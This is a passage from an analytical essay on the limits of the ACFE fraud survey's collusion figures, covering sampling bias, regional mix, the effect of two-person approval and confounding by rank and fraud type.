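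A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let c be the true share of frauds with several perpetrators, and let r be how many times more likely those frauds are to enter the survey than frauds by one person. The share in the survey is then

cr/(cr + 1 − c).

If r is 1, the survey's 49 per cent is also the true share. The true share is about 32 per cent if groups are twice as likely to enter the survey, and about 66 per cent if they are half as likely. Which figure is closest cannot be determined from the survey, because it doesn't measure r.

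The mix of countries also affects the overall share of cases involving collusion. The United States and Canada supplied 43 per cent of the cases that ACFE lists by region, and collusion was least common there and in Western Europe. It was most common in Sub-Saharan Africa and Southern Asia. If more examiners from those two regions had responded, the overall share would probably have been higher.

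A high share of collusion among frauds can be a sign that two-person approval works. Suppose a company would suffer 80 frauds by individuals and 20 by groups without a second signature. Requiring one stops 60 of the individual frauds and none of the group frauds. Total fraud falls from 100 cases to 40, while the share committed by groups rises from 20 to 50 per cent. A survey of the remaining frauds would make collusion look like a growing problem.

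Researchers cannot use these figures to calculate the chance that a particular override is pre-arranged, because the survey contains only frauds and they would also need the number of honest approvals.

The larger losses are equally hard to interpret. ACFE suggests that groups cause more damage partly because they are better able to get around controls, which is plausible. But senior people may have both access to larger sums and more subordinates to involve. In the survey, the median loss was $50,000 for frauds by ordinary employees and $475,000 for those by owners and executives. If every fraud cost exactly the median for its perpetrator's rank, and employees committed most solo frauds while executives led most group frauds, the median loss would be $50,000 for solo frauds and $475,000 for group frauds, even though accomplices had not increased any of the losses.

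The type of fraud could have a similar effect. Bribery normally takes at least two people, and the median loss in corruption cases was higher than in thefts and other misuse of an employer's assets. Causation may also run the other way, since a large theft may need more people. Investigators may search harder for accomplices when more money is missing, so some small frauds attributed to one person may have involved others. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare frauds of the same type, by people of similar rank and with similar opportunities to steal.

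The survey is also a poor guide to whether a different-team rule would have prevented the losses, because its main categories for accomplices do not show whether two employees shared a team or a manager. Vendors and customers, who made up 40 per cent of the answers about accomplices, do not normally appear in an employer's org graph. A rule comparing two employees would miss an agreement between one of them and a customer, which prosecutors allege happened at Punjab National Bank.
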